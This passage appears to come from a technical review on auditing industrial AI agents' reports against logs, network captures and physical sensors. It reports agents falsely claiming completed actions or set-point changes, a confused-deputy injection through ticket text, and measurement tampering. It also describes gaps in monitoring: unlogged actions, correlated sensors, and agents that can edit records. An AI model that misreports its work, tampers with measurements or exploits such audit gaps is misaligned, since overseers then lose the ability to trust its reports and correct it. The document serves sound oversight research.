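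Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone can't support a claim that every action followed a policy. Suppose the policy requires approval for every email, and the log contains two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no check that uses only the log can safely confirm the claim. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the missing email has no entry to sign. The same reasoning applies to a claim that the log is complete.

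The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, a signed log lists three emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender, because either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent it.

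Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent and its operators may leave out actions but never record one that didn't happen. This assumption does not hold for agents like those at the air-handling plant, which reported set-point changes they had not made. The impossibility result still holds without the assumption, because allowing false entries only makes the log less informative. But without it, an auditor can't treat the agent's entry as proof that an action took place.

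Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real records. Even if the agent's reports and logs match in both directions, the organisation can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. A gap can also arise after a command leaves the agent, as when the sputtering machine's software discarded a command without logging it.

### How independent is the auditor?

The auditor comparing the records may be another AI agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that auditors should grade their independence instead of just declaring it, and propose three scales from 0 to 3 for doing so.

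| Scale | What it measures | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | An outside party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| Substrate | Which technical components the auditor and the agent share | Same model, tools and hosting | No shared AI components and a separate route to the data |
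| Evidence | Who could have altered the records | Anyone, since the evidence is the agent's own account | Not even the provider, unless someone breaks the protected hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator-appointed auditor gets a 0 overall if it uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's account.

The second scale addresses a lack of independence between the agent and its auditor, the same problem that arises when two plant records come from one PLC. An auditor that runs on the same model as the agent will tend to miss the same faults, so it adds little.

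Ghanem and Al-Bander also distinguish the integrity of a record from its coverage. They cite a monitoring service that recorded the contents of public web addresses but stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. Seventy-four of its records ended exactly there. Such a record can have a valid signature but cover only the first part of the page. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

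Their most striking numbers come from a model, not from observed audits. In the model, a company's own audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to check an agent that processes invoices, relying on the provider's logs. The team finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the faults that those logs can show and that the first agent missed. This figure follows from two assumptions. The first is that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, which leaves it a 9.9 per cent chance of catching a fault that the first missed. The second is that the team reports 60 per cent of what it catches:

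$$0.099 \times 0.6 \approx 0.059.$$

With other plausible assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. In the model, an outside auditor with different technology and protected records catches and reports at least 77.3 per cent of each type of fault, but this figure falls to 45.8 per cent if the different technology is assumed to help less.

In the model, using the lowest grade as the overall grade also has a weakness. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets a lower overall grade than an auditor with a 2 on every scale, but the team catches and reports at least 51.6 per cent of each type of fault, compared with 45.8 per cent for the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to publish all three grades.

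## Does the check still work when the actor is a learned agent?

No published experiment appears to have run a SWaT-style check on an AI agent's own reports. The detectors at SWaT looked for intruders, and the large studies of false reports compared what coding agents wrote with their command logs. There is only indirect evidence on whether the method would work on a learned agent, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Much of it comes from a simulated power grid and from robots.

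### The closest experiment

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) used physics to test what AI agents asserted about a simulated rural power grid. Three agents work in sequence every 15 minutes. A forecaster predicts the demand and available renewable power at each point of the grid, and an estimator works out the voltages. The dispatcher, a very small language model, then sets the batteries and decides how much renewable power to curtail, or leave unused. It also reports the highest voltage that will result from its decision and the total power curtailed.

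The checker compares these claims with the grid's measurements and with a simplified model of the grid. For the stated voltage, the residual is

$$r_X = X - \max_n\,(v + S\,\Delta p)_n.$$

Here $X$ is the highest voltage the dispatcher states, $v$ is the list of estimated voltages, $\Delta p$ is the change in power that the dispatcher's action would cause at each point, and $S$ describes how strongly each voltage responds. This residual works like the tank balance, but with the agent's claim in place of the sensor's reading. A neural network combines it with several other residuals into a score for each claim.

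Bahi and Masrur inserted eight kinds of false claim into messages, such as a number in the wrong unit. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the checker flagged 81.4 per cent of the false messages. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.846, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.04. An autoencoder with no physical model of the dispatcher's actions scored 0.837, and the test was too small to show which was better.

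The physics helped most with claims that it tightly constrains. The checker scored 0.967 on voltage estimates and 0.905 on the dispatcher's messages. Bahi and Masrur also tried an older test that power engineers use to find faulty measurements. It worked well on voltage estimates (0.874), less well on the dispatcher's messages (0.605) and poorly on forecasts (0.357).

The agents also made mistakes of their own. The dispatcher misstated the total curtailment 18 times, and the checker flagged all 18 because the total can be calculated from the agents' other numbers. But it flagged only 26.9 per cent of the forecaster's own errors about demand, because demand at one point barely changes the grid's measurements.

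When Bahi and Masrur tested each type of message separately, the checker did worst on those that were outdated but internally consistent, scoring 0.224. This weakness matters for plants because an outdated read-back may have caused the agent's false report of a deposited layer at the sputtering machine.

The experiment ran entirely in simulation, most of the errors were artificial, and the checker used no network traffic. It also checked each message before the plant carried out the action, so it tested predictions rather than reports of completed actions.

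In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on real PLCs connected to simulated processes. They scored the agents from captured network packets, controller data and the process record, and did not accept the agents' own statements as evidence. The scores measure what the agents achieved, but not whether the agents reported it truthfully.

### Five claims in one report

Suppose an agent at SWaT reports that it commanded valve MV101 to open, the valve opened, and the tank refilled. It also says that it did nothing else and that it acted because the level was low. These five claims need different evidence.

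| Claim | Records that bear on it | Can they contradict it? | Can they confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I sent this command | Log written outside the agent, network capture | Yes, if every command must pass the logging point | Yes, if the log identifies the agent |
| The device obeyed | Read-back, separate instrument such as a flow meter | Yes, unless the reading is stale or false | Fairly well with a separate instrument, weakly with a read-back alone |
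| The process responded | Sensor record | Yes, for a large and prompt effect | The change itself, but not who caused it |
| I did nothing else | Complete outside log, sensor record | Yes, one unreported action is enough | Only if the records cover every route |
| I did it for this reason | None directly | Sometimes, if the reason includes a false fact | No |

An outside log or a network capture is a good way to check an agent's claim that it sent a command, because a command that had to pass a recorder either appears in the record or doesn't. The sensor record is a much poorer check. Agents do sometimes claim work for which they never sent a command. In Advani's study of coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, some agents read an app's state, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. Among the agents that gave an explicit completion signal, false claims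 of success made up 75.8 per cent of failures.

A successful reply to a command shows only that some program accepted the command. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives an example from computer-aided design, in which the software saves a part successfully but the dimension that was supposed to change is still 1.5 mm. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, point out that an action may have succeeded even if no reply arrives, so an agent that reports a failure may also be wrong.

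They tested their system on simulated process control, household tasks and robots. It stores a device's reply separately from evidence of the effect, and it distinguishes whether an action succeeded from whether its result still holds. If an agent opened valve MV101 at 10:00 and PLC1 closed it at 10:05, a check at 10:10 would find the valve closed even though the agent's report was true. The auditor therefore has to compare the report with records from the time it describes.

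The physical check works best on claims about the process, provided that the agent is reporting a measurement and not an inference from its command. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes agents that built a control program for a sorting machine. According to a deployment report, the program would not miss any sensor events while it was recognising an image, because it had already sent the conveyor a stop command. The commands were in the correct order, but the conclusion also depended on when the conveyor actually stopped and whether a sensor could change state before the program read it again.

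When a process is slow, sensor readings may not yet show whether an agent's claim is true. *Gamma* (2026) describes a checker for robot agents that can accept, correct, reject or defer a claim. A deferred claim has no effect until later camera images show whether it is true. In a plant, an auditor might have to defer a claim such as "the chamber is warming" for an hour or more.

An agent's claim that it did nothing else is easy to disprove but very hard to prove. Zhao and colleagues show that a single authenticated exception contradicts a claim about all of an agent's actions, whereas supporting the claim requires evidence that would have exposed any exception. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) similarly notes that silence in monitoring data can mean that all is well or that nobody was monitoring that part of the system. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore recommends committing in advance to the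 set of records that should exist, so that a missing one is noticeable.

Sensors can help a little here. If the reported actions account for the whole change in a tank's level, apart from noise, then nobody moved a large amount of water through that tank without reporting it. This comparison does not detect unreported changes in other tanks, small flows, or a changed set point that has not yet had an effect.

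The dispatcher in Bahi and Masrur's grid supplies what they call rationale values, which are the predicted voltage and curtailment. These values describe the action's consequences, so checking them doesn't test why the agent chose it.

To find out whether a false message came from bad input, Bahi and Masrur ran the agent again with true input. If the error disappeared, they attributed it to the input. By this test, 36.8 per cent of the dispatcher's own false messages came from an error in the forecast. An auditor who could rerun a plant agent might similarly learn whether its action depended on the level reading. The auditor would have to experiment on the agent, because plant data alone can't provide this evidence. The experiment would also only show what the agent's output depended on, which may differ from the reason the agent gave.

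### Why the method might carry over

The best argument for using these checks on AI agents is that the physics doesn't depend on who acts. Water enters the tank when the valve opens, whether an operator, an intruder or a language model sent the command, so the same tank balance applies.

For example, suppose an agent reports that it let water into a tank for ten minutes at half a litre a second, with the outlet closed. If the tank's base is one square metre, the level should have risen by

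$$0.5 \times 600 = 300 \text{ mm}.$$

If the sensor shows a rise of 2 mm, either the report or a reading is false, or some equipment has failed. An auditor can reach that conclusion without seeing the model's internals or guessing whether the agent meant to mislead. If the agent had claimed only a ten-second flow, the expected rise would be 5 mm, which could be hard to distinguish from noise.

Tests on robots provide some evidence that the state of the physical world can expose false reports. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on robot tasks. When Claude Code failed a task, it claimed to have completed it 82.1 per cent of the time, and Codex did so 70.9 per cent of the time. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, a separate judge looked only at the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims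 and 80.9 per cent of Codex's.

The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again, even though most of the evidence was available. Telling them about each failed action helped only slightly, reducing the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent. This supports checking the final state of the process separately, because every command can succeed while the task fails. However, the judge still missed between a fifth and a third of the false claims, and a camera image of a table is easier to interpret than a pressure trace.

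Checking a report also has an advantage over searching for an intruder. An intrusion detector has to test everything all the time because nobody announces an attack. A report names the device, the time and the expected effect, so the auditor has fewer things to test. A detector that runs once a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent raises about 86 false alarms a day. If an agent reports 20 actions a day and the auditor tests each report once at the same rate, the expected number is

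$$20 \times 0.001 = 0.02 \text{ a day},$$

or one false alarm every 50 days. The auditor could afford a much more sensitive threshold. But this applies only to actions that the agent reports, and someone still has to watch for the ones it leaves out.

The agent's report has to be specific enough to test. Bahi and Masrur define a claim as a statement by a named agent about one quantity, at one place and time, with one value. "The valve was open at 10:00" fits that form, but "the tank is fine" doesn't. The auditor also needs to know what should have happened. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes verification as comparing evidence of the outcome with an independently specified expectation. The comparison tests little if the agent chooses its own standard of success after acting.

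### The agent's traffic is authorised

An agent with permission to operate the plant sends ordinary commands from an approved address, so its traffic would probably look normal to a network monitor, as the insider's dosing change did when SWaT's monitor missed it in 2016.

This is a serious loss for a detector that looks for foreign traffic, but it matters much less for checking a report. The auditor checks whether the command appears in the capture and whether its target, value and time match the agent's claim, which doesn't require the command to look suspicious. Authorised traffic may even be easier to use, because the plant can give the agent its own identity and send all its commands along one known route.

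Even when an agent's report matches the network log, the command may be one that the plant's owners never wanted. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, warns of the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate permissions that someone else steers into misusing them, for instance through text in a support ticket that the agent reads. Comparing the report with the log would not reveal this, because the log records the command but not who influenced the agent to send it.

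More broadly, the survey finds that evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose problems, but much less complete for agents that make changes. It covers computer networks, but the few published tests of agents on industrial machines suggest that the same is true of plants.

### The agent may run the plant differently

An agent might keep a tank at a steadier level than the PLC does, open the valve more often, or prepare for demand it expects later. A detector trained on the PLC's usual pattern could then raise alarms about actions that were safe and truthfully reported.

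The obvious remedy is to check reports against physical rules such as the tank balance, which hold under any control strategy. Rules taken from the old control program may still help find actions that need an explanation.

Where a plant needs learned models as well, engineers can retrain them on data from the agent's normal operation. Bahi and Masrur say their system needs recalibration after any change to the agents, the meters or the layout of the grid. They moved their checker to a larger grid with a target false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the average rate was 5.97 per cent with the old calibration and 5.01 per cent with a new one. The difference is small, but the results with the old calibration varied considerably between runs.

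A bigger problem appeared within the original grid, where the checker wrongly flagged 16.74 per cent of true claims that shared a time step with a false one. When no false claim was present, it wrongly flagged 5.07 per cent, very close to the target. A false claim can disturb the residuals of other claims physically connected to it. The checker therefore detects that some claim is false more reliably than it identifies which one, and an auditor who rejected every flagged claim would reject many true ones.

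A company may update an agent's language model several times a year, and each version could operate the plant a little differently. If engineers collect new normal data and retrain the check each time, they have to make sure that the agent was working properly while they collected the data. Otherwise the check will be trained to accept the agent's mistakes as normal.

### Who caused the effect?

A reading forged by an intruder usually conflicts with other records, but an agent that reads a true measurement and then describes it creates no such conflict. If the level in T101 is rising, the agent can report a rising level whether it opened the valve, PLC1 opened it automatically or someone in the plant opened it by hand. The report matches the sensor in all three cases, so the match doesn't show who or what opened the valve.

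*Physical AI* (2026) warns that estimates from the same sensor should not automatically count as independent confirmation. If an agent reports a level it read from LIT101, the report is effectively a copy of the LIT101 reading. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* lists the same kind of failure, in which an agent treats two engineering reports as independent although both depend on one faulty model.

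People and AI auditors can easily miss this. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to examine the records of coding agents and label the evidence behind their conclusions. The models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence was corroborated. Much of what they relied on was the agent's own words.

A simple calculation shows how much a matching sensor reading is worth. Let $D$ be the event that the agent opened the valve, and let $E$ be the evidence. Bayes' rule gives

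$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose the auditor starts with no opinion, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Suppose also that the level rises 98 per cent of the time when the agent opens the valve and 50 per cent when it doesn't, because PLC1 often refills the tank by itself. Finally, suppose an outside log is correct 99 per cent of the time. The table compares three pieces of evidence using these invented numbers.

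| Evidence | Probability if the agent opened the valve | Probability if it did not | Resulting probability that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level rose | 0.98 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Level did not rise | 0.02 | 0.50 | 4% |
| Outside log contains the command | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% |

A flat level nearly rules out the agent's claim, but a rising level supports it only modestly. The sensor record is therefore much more useful for contradicting a report than for confirming who took the action.

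The network record can help with this problem. When PLC1 opens MV101 automatically, no supervisory command crosses Level 1. If the capture contains a command from the agent just before the valve moved, the agent is a much more likely cause. If it contains no such command and the agent had no other route, the agent probably reported the PLC's action as its own. This is the strongest reason to keep both network and sensor records, even though the traffic looks ordinary.

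An agent's reports are harder to check against physical sensors when other people use the same plant. At the air-handling plant that Joo and Kim studied, two of the six runs meant to warm the chamber never reached the target. Both started on weekdays, after other groups' experiments had left the chamber warmer than usual. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. The chamber's temperature during those hours would have been poor evidence for or against any set-point change the agent reported, because the chamber was presumably still cooling from another group's experiment.

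The same plant had also had an unexplained series of set-point changes that came from outside the agent's server. No such changes occurred during the live runs, but the incident shows that an effect may come from a source the auditor hasn't considered.

Bahi and Masrur tested attribution. Their checker named the right agent in 82.2 per cent of the time steps with an inserted error, and in 94.7 per cent of those where it had flagged at least one claim. A simpler rule that blamed the first flagged agent in the chain was right 64.5 per cent of the time. The results are encouraging, but the checker had only three agents to choose from and was trained on the same eight types of error it was tested on. The possible causes also didn't include an operator, a leaking pipe or an automatic controller.

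### When several signals agree

Bilal and colleagues propose a general test for whether different records fit together. They wrote it for computer networks, where the records are numerical measurements, traces that follow a request through several programs, and text logs:

$$\text{Consistent} = \mathbf{1}\{d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta\}.$$

The three $\phi$ terms are features computed from the measurements, traces and logs. The function $d$ measures how much they disagree, and $\delta$ is the largest disagreement the test allows. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers would set $\delta$ using clean data before testing the system against attacks.

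One choice for $d$ is the largest difference between any two signals, divided by the normal noise. Suppose three estimates of a flow are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 litres a second, the normal noise is 0.01 and the limit on $d$ is 3. The largest difference is 0.02, so $d$ is 2 and the signals are consistent. If the third estimate were zero, $d$ would be 51 and the test would fail.

Bilal and colleagues warn that "correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong". If all three flow estimates come from one PLC that holds an old value, $d$ may be close to zero even after the water has stopped. A low $d$ means that the signals agree, which is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Adding the agent's report as a fourth signal doesn't help if the agent got its number from the same PLC.

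One of the methods Bahi and Masrur compared checks claims against AI models instead of sensors. It trains five more forecasters and five more estimators, samples the dispatcher repeatedly, and flags any claim that differs from the results. The method was excellent at finding false forecasts that the researchers had inserted, scoring 0.986. But it flagged only 19.4 per cent of the original forecaster's natural errors, because the extra forecasters had learned from the same data and tended to make the same mistakes. Testing only on inserted errors would therefore have greatly overstated how well the method works.

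The formula is more useful as a warning than as proof. When the signals disagree, Bilal and colleagues recommend getting further confirmation or reducing the agent's autonomy, but they don't treat agreement as enough to trust the agent. They propose the formula but don't measure how well it would work on an agent's reports.

### The agent may have access to the records

An intruder normally has to break into the historian to change it, but an agent might be given write access as part of its job, for example to correct a sensor's label or store a calibration. If the agent can also edit the records that an auditor uses, a match between its report and those records is weak evidence that the report is accurate, even if the agent has never changed anything improperly.

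Owners control an agent's permissions, so they can let it operate a valve without letting it edit the valve's history. Dai and colleagues applied a strict form of this separation to software agents. The programs that kept their outside log used separate database accounts, and each run took place in a network whose only exit was the logging program. No outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. The model's supplier also stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the outside log exactly.

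A plant is harder to seal off because it has manual valves, maintenance laptops and controllers that act by themselves, so a complete log of the agent's commands won't include every event in the process. The separation can still make the record of the agent's own actions trustworthy. For other events, the auditor depends on instruments whose readings the agent can't edit.

### Measurement tampering

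An agent that can't access the stored data can still influence what the sensors measure, because it controls the equipment around them. This could allow what AI safety researchers call measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a well-known 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault while its owners judge the result through a camera. Training might teach the system to keep the diamond safe, or only to make it look safe on camera. The owners can't tell which from the image. The report discusses how they could get the system to reveal what it knows about the diamond itself.

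*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) made this thought experiment testable. It provides text datasets in which each example has several measurements of an outcome. When all the measurements look good, a detector has to determine whether the outcome really occurred. The paper's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but were far from solving the problem.

A consistency check would pass these cases because all the measurements agree. The paper's datasets consist of prepared examples, and it leaves training a system that acts, and measuring its success more directly, to future work. It also encourages research on techniques that use a model's internals. An auditor who can't inspect the agent's internals can't use those techniques, so the remaining option is a measurement that the agent can't influence.

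It is debatable how worried plant owners should be today. Nothing in the published accounts of the air-handling plant or the sputtering machine suggests that an agent altered a reading. The agents' text was wrong, which is much easier to expose with an outside record than an altered reading would be. The risk would probably grow if developers rewarded agents in training for good plant readings or for passing the consistency check, because training would then favour any behaviour that earned the reward.

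Later work on software agents gives some reason to be optimistic about separate measurements. When Dai and colleagues had the program surrounding a model change failed test results to passes, a separate record of how each test had ended still exposed the change. But the model did not alter the results itself, and the program that did had no influence over the record.
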